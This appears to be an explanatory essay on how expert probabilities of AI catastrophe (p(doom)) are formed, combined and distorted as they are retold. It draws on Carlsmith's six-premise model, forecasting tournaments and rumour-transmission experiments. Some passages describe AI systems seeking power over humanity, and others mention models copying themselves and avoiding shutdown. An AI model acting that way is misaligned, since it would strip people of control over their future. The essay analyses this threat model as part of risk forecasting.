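# How expert probabilities of AI catastrophe come to be heard as certain predictions

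## What experts mean when they give a probability of AI catastrophe

Some artificial intelligence researchers believe that the technology could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Many of them estimate how likely this is, and insiders call this probability p(doom). Well-known people have given figures from under 0.01% to over 99.9%. Politicians and investment strategists now quote such figures, which also appear on the television news. When the figures are repeated this way, one person's uncertain judgement may sound like a forecast of what is going to happen.

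### Frequencies and degrees of belief

A probability can be a frequency. A fair die shows a three in about one roll out of six, which anyone can check by rolling it many times. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt found from parish death records that roughly 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. *Not Even Wrong*, a Cosmos Institute essay critical of p(doom), points out that anyone with the same records could repeat his calculation.

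The meaning of "a 1 in 6 chance of rain tomorrow" is less obvious, because we can't repeat tomorrow many times and count how often it rains. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*, a 2023 article by a data scientist, explains that we can still check the forecaster by looking at every day for which the forecast was 1 in 6. If it rained on about a sixth of those days, the forecaster is well calibrated.

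The second sense of the word is subjective probability, a number for how strongly someone believes something. The Cosmos Institute gives the example of a person who thinks there is a 50% chance that a meeting will be a waste of time. That person is judging from the agenda and the list of attendees, not from a record of past meetings. The only formal requirement is that the person's probabilities be consistent, so they must also give a 50% chance that the meeting won't be a waste of time. A colleague could give a 20% chance that the same meeting will be a waste of time and still meet that requirement.

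Every p(doom) is a number of this second sort. Humanity has never gone extinct, so there are no past cases to count, and if AI did cause extinction, nobody would be left to check the forecasts. It is also unclear which past events are most comparable. The philosopher Alan Hájek has argued that this difficulty, the reference class problem, affects subjective probabilities as much as frequencies. Someone who groups AI extinction with new technologies that went wrong will start from a different number than someone who groups it with catastrophes that befell a whole species, and no rule settles which grouping is right.

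A good forecasting record on other subjects does little to make someone's probability of AI catastrophe more reliable. "Superforecasters" earned their unusually accurate records on short-range political and economic questions with plenty of precedents and quick feedback. The Cosmos Institute concludes that a p(doom), as such a probability is often called, reflects the speaker's state of mind and gives no information about the world, and that estimates that vary this widely are about as useful as no estimate.

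That last step goes too far, because people have to act on one-off judgements all the time, and a number at least lets a listener distinguish "I would be astonished" from "I am seriously worried". The 2023 article suggests a more modest use for such figures, as a ranking. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at 1 in 6. Within that total, Ord gave asteroids 1 in a million, climate change 1 in 1,000 and AI 1 in 10, and said the figures mostly indicate an order of magnitude. A reader can learn from them which dangers Ord thinks are worse, and by roughly how much, without treating "1 in 10" as a measurement.

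The same disagreement came up in public in the autumn of 2026. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, sees a 10% to 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity in the coming decades. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called this figure "not grounded on science". Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. Huang is right about where the number comes from, but a person can still have good reason to act on a danger without knowing its exact size, as Hinton argues. The bus comparison does make the number seem slightly better founded than it is, because buses crash often enough for someone to count the crashes.

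How far people can rely on a probability of AI catastrophe depends on what they use it for. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) writes that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. That is 0.001 times a world population of a little over eight billion. The calculation supports taking a small reduction seriously, and it works for any reduction of about that size. The Cosmos Institute objects to people who defend p(doom) as a rough heuristic when challenged and then multiply it by billions of lives as if it were data. The objection seems fair when applied to the multiplication, but weaker as a reason to reject the rough estimate itself.

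### Where p(doom) came from

The expression "p(doom)" seems to go back to 2009, when the programmer Tim Tyler used it in a comment on LessWrong, a website where self-described rationalists discuss, among other things, how to reason with probabilities. It was something of an inside joke, and it stayed within that community for more than a decade.

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a far more capable language model than the public had seen before. Geoffrey Hinton left Google that spring, citing his age but also warning that the technology was increasingly dangerous. On 30 May hundreds of AI experts and other public figures signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement gave no probability, but interviewers had already begun to ask for one. *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote* transcribes an exchange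 from March 2023 in which CBS asked Hinton to put a number on the chance of AI wiping out humanity. Hinton laughed, said it was somewhere between "naught percent and 100 percent", and added only that it was "not inconceivable".

By December *The New York Times* was describing p(doom) as a "morbid new statistic". Shendruk (2026) rejects that description in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calling the figure "a hunch with a percent sign" because nobody has measured anything.

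The term "p(doom)" has never had a fixed meaning. According to Axios' September 2026 explainer *Here's how AI could kill us all*, some speakers mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. Gowers specifies in the first paragraph that "x-risk", short for existential risk, will mean only extinction by AI. The definition can change the probability a great deal. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, wrote in April 2023 that there was a roughly even chance of humanity irreversibly damaging its future within ten years of building powerful AI. His figure for an AI takeover was only about 20%, but a headline could give either number as his "p(doom)".

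### Who says what

The figures below come from different years and answer somewhat different questions, as the last column shows.

| Speaker | Figure | Date | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | under 0.01% | April 2024 | AI wiping out humanity |
| Toby Ord, philosopher | 1 in 10 | 2020 | existential catastrophe from AI in the next century |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | over 10% | September 2026 | AI killing all humans within the next decade |
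| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | June 2024, repeated since | extinction or AI takeover, depending on the interview |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | September 2025 | things going "really, really badly" |
| Scott Aaronson, computer scientist | 5–50% | October 2026 | depends on the definition of doom |
| Geoffrey Irving, AI safety researcher | 50% | October 2026 | doom, if someone creates artificial superintelligence |
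| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | listed by Axios, September 2026 | doom |

Some of this disagreement arises because the experts are estimating different things. Irving gives 50% on the assumption that someone builds a machine far more intelligent than people, and Amodei's 25% covers outcomes short of extinction. But LeCun and Yampolskiy would disagree under any definition. The Cosmos Institute asks readers to imagine cardiologists who look at the same scans and put the risk of heart failure at 0.1% and at 99%. A patient would conclude that the scans weren't enough to determine the risk.

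Several of the people who give these numbers describe them as guesses. LeCun says any guess is a wild one. Hinton told CNN, in a remark quoted by Axios, that people who estimate such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling". In a 2026 BBC interview, he called 10% "not unreasonable" and added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate (Harford, 2026, *The problem with P(doom)*). The uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from lack of knowledge rather than from chance with known odds, as in a lottery. Differences between experts' numbers are therefore evidence of how little anyone knows, and a listener who hears only one number misses that evidence.

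### Guesses, surveys, calculations and scenarios

All the entries in the table are personal guesses, some of them careful. The public also hears statements about AI catastrophe that come from surveys, calculations and scenarios, and a listener should treat each kind differently.

A survey result is usually a median, the middle answer when all the answers are sorted by size. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and forecasters about threats to humanity. Specialists in existential risk had the highest median of any group for extinction by AI before 2100, at 4.75%. In nearly every group, individual answers ranged from 0% to about 75%. Shendruk objects that combining many baseless numbers yields one baseless number. That is true of the median as a measurement of the danger, but it is still a good measurement of opinion, provided that whoever quotes it describes it as opinion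 and mentions how far apart the answers were. The same applies to the AI Impacts surveys, in which thousands of AI researchers have answered similar questions.

A calculation derives the probability from inputs by a stated method. In 2022 the French scientist Jean-Marc Salotti used the record of impacts on the moon to estimate the chance of an extinction-sized asteroid hitting the Earth in the next century, and arrived at about 1 in 300 million. Ord's personal estimate for asteroids was some 300 times higher, so a guess and a calculation can differ widely even where data exist. There is no comparable record for AI catastrophe. A model of AI risk can make its author's reasoning visible, but its result is no more reliable than its crucial inputs, which are themselves subjective probabilities.

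Forecasts made by AI systems are harder to classify. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of disasters of various sizes. They put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. These figures look like the result of a calculation, but for the largest disasters the AI forecasters have the same shortage of precedents as people do. The project also covers much smaller losses, down to a thousand lives or a billion pounds, and people can check those forecasts as the years pass.

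Finally, a scenario is one detailed story of how the future might go, chosen from many possible ones. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, is the best-known example in this field. A scenario may contain no probability. It is meant to make people think about what a number leaves out. Harford retells an anecdote from the strategist Kees van der Heijden about planners at a mainframe manufacturer who carefully forecast world demand for computing power, in millions of instructions per second, but hadn't thought seriously about whether that power would sit in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. A story about laptops and consoles would have helped them more than an accurate graph. Each detail the author adds makes a scenario easier to picture but less likely to come true in full.

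### The six qualifiers

To fix vague forecasts, Tetlock tied each one to something observable and set a deadline. Forecasts of AI catastrophe need both, but a full claim has six qualifiers: whose view it is, the exact event, the time limit, the conditions, the spread of opinion and the basis. Hinton's "10 to 20%" shows how much each of them can matter.

| Qualifier | In Hinton's case |
|---|---|
| Whose view | Hinton's, after allowing for what other people think. In June 2024 his own independent impression was over 50% |
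| Event | AI taking control, in one interview; AI wiping out humanity, in another report |
| Time limit | "The coming decades", or none |
| Conditions | AI becomes much smarter than people. It is unclear whether the figure assumes this or includes the chance that it won't happen |
| Spread | Pretty much all experts, he says, would agree on more than 1% and less than 99% |
| Basis | A "wild guess" |

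The takeover version, the 1% and 99% limits and the words "wild guess" come from a broadcast interview reported in Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, but the extinction version is Constantin's. Humans could lose control to machines without dying out, so the same range is unlikely to be the best estimate for both events unless Hinton thinks that losing control almost always leads to extinction.

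Time limits deserve more attention than they get, because similar percentages over different periods can imply very different levels of danger. Ord gives 1 in 10 for a century, and Hubinger gives "over 10%" for a decade. If the danger were constant, 10% per century would be about 1% per decade, while 10% per decade would add up to about 65% over a century (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Even if the danger isn't constant, the two estimates are far apart.

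Conditions have a similar effect. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing assuming another is true. Irving's 50%, for example, assumes that someone builds superintelligence. A person who accepted that figure but thought there was only a 40% chance of anyone building superintelligence would put the overall risk from it at 20%.

People leave most of these qualifiers out in conversation. This does little harm among specialists, who know that a p(doom) is a personal credence and can ask about the rest, but outsiders may not know this. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) believes that most non-technical people, including journalists, hear "10%" from a senior researcher and take it for an expert estimate. The Cosmos Institute likewise imagines a viewer who hears an investment strategist on CNBC put the chance of humanity's destruction by mid-century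 at 50/50 and assumes that someone has estimated the actual odds. Both critics are guessing at how audiences interpret these numbers, which researchers can test. Which of the six qualifiers are lost between the expert and the public, when are they lost, and does it matter?

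## How a chain of conditions becomes a single number

A probability of AI catastrophe usually rests on several separate judgements about whether very capable AI will exist, whether people can control it and what happens if they can't. The final figure replaces all of them, so some information is lost before the expert tells anyone the number. Most people never write down the steps behind their figure. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, wrote his down in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which put the chance of one kind of catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%.

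### Carlsmith's six premises

The catastrophe Carlsmith describes begins with AI systems that outperform the best humans at work that brings power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make plans and understand what they could do with more power. If such a system's goals differ from what its makers intended, it may try to gain power over people, because power helps with most goals. Carlsmith split this story into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

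| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, if the earlier premises hold | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
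| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The inputs aren't equally well worked out. The 65% is Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress. He didn't defend it in the report, and he invited readers with a different forecast to use theirs. The 80% allows for the possibility that companies do most of their work with collections of narrow systems that never plan anything. Carlsmith gave the last premise 95% and admitted he hadn't thought about it very much.

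Carlsmith found the third premise much harder to judge and gave it a probability of 40%. Developers select systems that do well on measurable tests, without directly controlling or understanding the goals that result, so he expected that a completely safe system would be very difficult to build. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it actually meets, and developers might train out most power-seeking or catch it in testing before release.

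For the fourth premise, he expected some smaller accidents to serve as warnings but doubted that every company and country would heed them. The fifth is again 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, still falls far short of disempowering everyone.

The same table gives several figures for the risk. The overall risk is 5%, or 8% assuming the systems become feasible by 2070 (5.1 divided by 0.65). The chance of the trillion-dollar damage is 14%. Hadshar, in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, lists the 14% beside forecasts of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity, and the 5% beside forecasts of extinction. A footnote warns that definitions may differ. In fact, Carlsmith cites an estimate that Covid cost the United States alone $16 trillion, so a trillion dollars of damage needn't involve anything like that many deaths. The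 5% is for humanity losing power, which people might survive.

Small changes to the inputs have a large effect on the result. Carlsmith put 40% on both the third and the fifth premise. If a reader puts 60% on each of them and agrees with him about everything else, the result is 11.6%. With 20% on each, it is 1.3%. Carlsmith ran a similar test with low and high values for all the premises and got results from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, partly "depending on my mood".

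In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note gives no new figures for the six premises. Raising the third and fifth to 60% would bring the total above 10%, but so would raising the first to 90% and the third to 60%, which gives 10.7%. The second pair of changes depends heavily on how soon powerful AI arrives, which plays no part in the first pair. A reader who knows only the new total can't tell what changed his mind.

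### Why multiplying stages can mislead

Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct mathematics. The trouble comes from the numbers people put in and the routes they leave out.

In a well-known example, the forecaster Nate Silver reasoned before the 2016 presidential primaries that Donald Trump would have to get through six stages to win the Republican nomination, with a 50% chance at each. Multiplying the six chances together gives about 2%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, objected that Silver should have asked how likely Trump was to pass the sixth stage if he had already passed five, according to *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016). By late March Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, but prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of winning the nomination, according to *Multiple stage fallacy*.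 A low forecast in advance may still have been reasonable, since the nomination surprised many people.

A simplified case shows the size of the error. Suppose the world is equally likely to be fragile, in which case each of six stages towards disaster has a 90% chance of happening, or robust, in which case each has a 30% chance. Before anything happens, the chance of any one stage is 60%, and someone who multiplies six of these together gets an overall probability of 4.7%. But if the first stage happens, the fragile world becomes three times as likely as the robust one, so the chance of the second stage rises to 75%. If that happens too, the chance of the third is 84%, and the chances of later stages approach 90%. The correct overall probability is about 27%.

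Carlsmith did make his probabilities conditional, and he listed this danger among the possible biases in his method. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* points out that it is hard to change one's mind far enough in response to something one is only imagining, so knowing about the danger may not be enough to avoid it. If Carlsmith underestimated how closely his premises are connected, his 5% estimate was too low.

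People also dislike giving very high probabilities, and this matters more when an argument has more steps. Ten steps at 90% multiply to 35%, but ten steps at 98% multiply to 82%. To check for this, Carlsmith rewrote his argument with three premises instead of six, and then in terms of things going well. Each version implied a risk of about 5%. He didn't put much weight on the agreement, though, because he had deliberately kept his answers consistent and was already used to thinking in six steps.

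The chain also leaves out some routes to catastrophe. Carlsmith called his figure a lower bound because AI could take power without all six premises being true, and said he would add perhaps a percentage point or two to account for this. He excluded cases in which AI helps the wrong people gain power, an omission that could be large. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, estimates a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from loss of control, and 12% once other AI catastrophes are included. Both figures assume that someone develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can do, by 2070.

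*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes how adding up routes to disaster can also mislead. Someone who lists ten independent ways for AI to cause a disaster, and gives each a 5% chance because they are reluctant to go lower, gets a 40% chance of at least one. If the right figure for each was 0.5%, the total should have been about 5%.

Giving one number without any steps doesn't avoid these problems, because it may hide how many things have to happen. Carlsmith had two other doubts that rearranging the premises would not remove. His argument seemed to him "a very specific way things could go", and detailed pictures of the future are usually wrong, which is a reason to suspect that his figure was too high. The people he discussed it with most were friends and colleagues already worried about AI, which may be another reason to suspect this.

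### An average of very different risks

A calculation like Carlsmith's can also give a sensible average that hides how much the possible answers vary. Suppose each of the same six stages has an even chance of being either 90% or 30% likely, independently of the others. The average risk is now 4.7%, and this time that is the right figure for someone who knows no more. But the risk is 2% or less in 42 of the 64 equally likely combinations, and 53% in the one where every stage is 90% likely.

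If researchers could find out which steps were dangerous, about two times in three the risk would turn out to be less than half their original estimate. Occasionally it would be more than ten times their original estimate. The average is reasonable to use for a decision made today, but choosing what to study requires knowing which step is the most uncertain. These results also depend on the steps being independent. If their probabilities are all high or all low together, as in the fragile and robust worlds, the risk is 53% half the time and below 0.1% the other half. Carlsmith also tried drawing his inputs from ranges, and noted that this fails to capture some of the correlations.

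### Sceptics and worriers

Other people's chains of conditions produce different numbers, and arguing seems to do little to resolve the differences. The Forecasting Research Institute ran its 2022 study of 169 experts and forecasters as a tournament. From June to October, the participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their forecasts. Nobody could check a forecast for 2100 in time to pay for it, so the organizers rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say and offered money for persuading others.

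The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. "Extinction" here included a fall in the world population to below 5,000. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 2.13% and 12%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that "few minds were changed". The format may be part of the reason, as one participant recalled that feedback from teammates often took more than a week, by which time the question had faded from memory.

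Some of the gap comes from a condition that the medians don't show. Hadshar reports a survey after the tournament in which the organizers asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. The estimates rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the experts. The superforecasters' original estimate was therefore lower partly because they doubted that the technology would arrive in time. Even when both groups assumed it would, the experts' median was six times as high.

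The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and much more contact between them. It recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven AI experts who were concerned about AI. It found the concerned experts through Open Philanthropy staff and the wider effective altruism movement, where many people worry about AI. Both groups read background papers, talked online and on video calls, and looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would do most to change their minds. The sceptics typically spent 80 hours on this and the concerned experts 31.

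The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12% over eight weeks, and the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%. Many participants said that their changes had nothing to do with the arguments they had heard, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Each side could summarize the other's case well, so they hadn't misunderstood one another. The final gap was still more than 160-fold, but the institute had chosen these people because they disagreed, so the gap doesn't show how far apart experts are in general.

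The two groups agreed about the first condition. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important kinds of mental work. They disagreed about how soon AI would then far surpass humans at everything, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

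The medians were 40% and 30% for a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or very low well-being. Changing the deadline and the event removed most of the disagreement, which eight weeks of discussion had barely reduced. A listener who hears "0.12%" might think the sceptics consider AI safe, but many of them thought their own figures were worryingly high.

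The two groups disagreed partly because the sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust arguments with several steps. Most of this disagreement won't be settled soon. One of the questions most likely to narrow it was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that models had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. The institute estimated that the answer would close only about 5% of the gap.

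Track records haven't settled it either. By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of that happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. These results are a reason to distrust the superforecasters on the pace of AI. But across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports almost no correlation between accuracy on those questions and beliefs about existential risk.

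### The newer rounds

Since 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for forecasts. Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that roughly half of the total variation in experts' forecasts comes from each expert's own uncertainty and roughly half from disagreement among experts, neither of which a median shows on its own.

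In the spring of 2026, the panel gave forecasts for the first condition in the chain, the arrival of AGI. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed and, if so, expected it in 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has the heading "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", which is easy to misread. The 2050 date applies only to the 80% of cases in which AGI arrives at all. Half of that 80% gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so on these figures AGI is more likely than not to arrive after 2050 or never.

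Such forecasts can also go out of date quickly. In the same round, experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, METR measured a model at 3.1 hours.

In the next round, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100. The median estimate depended heavily on how capable AI would be in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a median of 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant at that point, and 10% if it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

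Two people could accept both of those figures and still arrive at different overall risks. Suppose one thinks there is a 25% chance of rapid progress and the other thinks there is a 75% chance. If we ignore anything between the two scenarios, the first would put the overall risk at 4% and the second at 8%. They disagree only about how fast AI will improve, but they would seem to disagree about how dangerous it is.

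The choice of event changes the number even more than the condition does. In the same round, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an incident with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. A headline about the chance of "AI disaster" could take 62%, 10% or 2% from the same survey.

### Chance and ignorance

Two experts may also give the same number for the same event and mean very different things by it. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains this with a six-sided die. An observer has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank, and might say the chance of rolling a star is 1 in 3 based on those three. But the die may have anywhere from one to four stars, so the true chance could be as low as 1 in 6 or as high as 4 in 6. The observer's uncertainty comes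 from both the randomness of the roll and ignorance of the hidden sides. Lohn argues that most of the uncertainty in AI risk is ignorance.

A 10% probability can describe a chance that recurs with each trial or uncertainty about a single fixed fact. Suppose one person has examined a ten-sided die and found a star on exactly one side. Another has a die in a sealed cup, knows only that its sides are either all stars or all blank, and thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that they are stars. Both give a 10% chance of a star on the first roll. If it comes up blank, the first person still says 10% for the next roll, but the second says zero. Over ten rolls, the chance of at least one star is 65% for the first die but still only 10% for the second. Likewise, a risk of 10% per decade comes to 65% over a century only if each decade's risk is independent of the others. If the uncertainty is about whether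 advanced AI is controllable at all, the total could be much lower.

For a decision that nobody can repeat, both people have the same reason to take a 10% danger seriously. But the person with the sealed cup would also gain a great deal from looking inside. A government can't tell which of these situations it is in from a probability without its basis. Lohn therefore suggests asking experts separately how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe.

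An answer that depends on how the question is asked is a sign of ignorance. In a survey of the public for the 2022 tournament, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. When a reader pointed this out below the institute's announcement, a staff member replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that experts, who mostly had settled views already, were probably less susceptible.

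### What one figure leaves out

An expert who gives a single figure has already dropped three of the six qualifiers: the conditions, the spread and the basis. Multiplying the conditions together hides them, so a listener can't work back from 5% to the 65% chance that the technology will exist. The single figure also leaves out Carlsmith's range of 1% to 40% and the estimates of 0.12% and 20% from others who have studied the question for weeks. And the listener can't tell whether the number came from a written argument, a survey or the expert's mood.

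A probability can stay attached to the person who holds it, the event and the time limit if the expert states them all in the same sentence, but even careful experts don't always do so. When Carlsmith moved to the AI company Anthropic in November 2025, he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that the technology such companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. He made clear that he was speaking only for himself, but he gave no date and didn't break the probability down into premises.

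## How qualifiers fall away as a claim is passed on

An expert's estimate usually reaches the public through colleagues, press officers and journalists, and then through listeners who repeat it to friends. Psychologists and sociologists studied what happens to claims as people pass them on long before anyone gave a p(doom), using folk tales, rumours, medical research and economic forecasts. Several of their findings concern the kinds of detail an estimate of AI risk depends on.

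### Retelling experiments

The Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people read a story and write it down from memory, then gave each version to the next person, who did the same. His best-known text was "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American tale that his British participants found strange. In *Remembering* (1932), Bartlett reported that the story became shorter and more conventional with each retelling. Canoes became boats, and people dropped the ghosts or explained them away. They remembered the gist and filled in the rest from what they expected a story to be like, without meaning to deceive the next reader.

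The Harvard psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman adapted the method to study wartime rumours. In the experiments they describe in *The Psychology of Rumor* (1947), one person looked at a picture and described it to a second, who hadn't seen it and described it to a third, and so on. After five or six retellings, about 70% of the details had gone, most of them early. Allport and Postman called this loss "levelling". The few details that remained then made up the whole story, an effect they called "sharpening". People also changed details to fit their expectations. One picture showed a white man with a razor arguing with a Black man on a subway train, and in more than half of the experiments someone said the Black man was holding the razor.

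Levelling alone can change the meaning of a forecast. Suppose an expert says there is a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity, calls this a wild guess, and adds that it depends on someone building superintelligence. If a listener passes on only that the expert talked about AI wiping out humanity, the listener has invented nothing, but the message now sounds like a prediction.

### Chains about risk

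Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier tried the method on a real and disputed risk in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (2015). They chose triclosan, an antibacterial agent that almost none of the participants had heard of. The first person in each of 15 chains spent 18 minutes reading six media articles with differing views of triclosan, then discussed it with a second person for as long as they liked. The second person talked to a third, and so on for up to ten people.

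The researchers identified 61 pieces of information in the conversations. In a typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 of them, the second passed on 13, and only three reached the end, all distorted. Although every chain started from the same articles, one came to focus on Greenpeace protests, another on breastfeeding and a third on environmental damage.

Statements about triclosan's dangers lasted longer than reassuring ones. On the curves that Moussaïd and colleagues fitted to their data, the number of negative statements had fallen to about 24% of its starting level by the tenth person, and the number of positive ones to about 11%. People who thought triclosan more dangerous tended to pass on a more alarming version, though the correlation was weak (0.25). Listeners in turn moved towards what they heard. In the computer model that the team built from these results, the listener's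 view changes like this:

new view = old view + s × (message − old view)

Views run from 0 (not dangerous) to 1 (extremely dangerous), and a message's value is the share of its positive and negative statements that are negative. The experiment gave an s of about 0.45, meaning that a listener's view moves about 45% of the way towards the message's value. Someone who starts at 0.65 and hears a message that is 90% negative therefore moves to about 0.76, then passes on a message that leans the same way. When the team simulated chains of like-minded people, even a balanced message drifted towards what the group already thought, and after enough retellings the original content had almost no influence.

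People can pass on an impression of danger without the facts behind it. That isn't always bad. Hinton means his estimate as a warning, so a listener who remembers only that he is worried has arguably understood him.

In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) had people pass messages along chains, seven about nuclear energy, which people tend to dread, and seven about food additives, which they dread less. There were 154 participants in all. The first person in each chain read four articles covering benefits and dangers, then wrote a message for the next. Of the statements that were either positive or negative, 74% were negative in the nuclear chains and 65% in the food additive chains. The negative share rose along the nuclear chains but showed no significant trend for additives. The nuclear chains are probably the better guide to AI catastrophe, which would be deadly and outside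 most people's control, as dreaded risks typically are.

Jagiello and Hills also tested whether balanced information could correct the message. They split each chain in two at the sixth position. In one branch the sixth person saw the original articles as well as the fifth person's message, and in the other only the message. Those who saw the articles distorted 20% of the statements, compared with 61% in the other branch, and added more new material. But their messages weren't significantly less negative than the other branch's, and on nuclear energy they were still clearly more negative than the first person's. With only seven chains on each topic, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that publishing the full context after an alarming headline will undo the headline's impression.

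Both teams measured how negative the messages became, but neither counted how often qualifiers like "might" were kept. A negative message can still be tentative, as in "Triclosan might cause cancer", so these measurements don't show how certain the messages became.

### Losing track of reliability

An experiment with economic forecasts comes much closer to the case of AI risk. Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025), in *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*, recorded short forecasts that house prices in an American city or the revenue of an American retailer would rise or fall. Some speakers sounded confident or cited good sources, and others said they weren't at all confident or cited obviously poor ones. The researchers asked 540 people to listen and then record their own versions, with a chance of a $20 bonus for affecting later listeners' beliefs in the same way as the original.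 Another 1,510 people heard either an original or a retelling.

About 90% of retellings included the forecast, but only 30% to 45% included anything about its reliability. The longest retellings mentioned reliability no more often than the others, so lack of space wasn't the reason it was left out.

People who heard the originals rated the reliable forecasts 1.18 standard deviations above the unreliable ones. Among people who heard retellings, the difference was 0.12, so one retelling lost about 90% of the information about reliability. The corresponding difference between forecasts of a rise and forecasts of a fall shrank from 1.37 to 0.88, a loss of about a third. In a later version of the paper, *The transmission of reliable and unreliable information*, Graeber, Noy and Roth (2026) say more cautiously that, overall, retelling loses more than twice as much of the information about reliability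 as of the claim itself.

Stating confidence as a number didn't solve the problem. In a further experiment, the speakers predicted a change of, for example, 8% and said they were either "more than 90% confident" or "only 10% confident". About 45% of the retellers passed on the size of the change, but only 25% passed on the confidence figure. Listeners again lost nearly 90% of the information about reliability.

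The retellers remembered how reliable the original was, but this didn't come to mind while they were speaking. Asked afterwards, they could judge the original's reliability as well as people who had just heard it, and they considered reliability about as important to pass on as the forecast itself. When Graeber and colleagues put a reminder in large red type on the recording screen, nearly 80% of the retellings mentioned reliability, and the loss of reliability information fell to 39%. The loss of the forecast itself rose to 53%, possibly because people had less attention left for it.

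People seldom get such a reminder in ordinary conversation. The researchers used a language model to search recorded British conversations and found about 71,000 questions. In 102 of them, the speaker asked how certain or reliable the answer was. Speakers asked this in two of nearly 20,000 questions about things the other person could know only second-hand.

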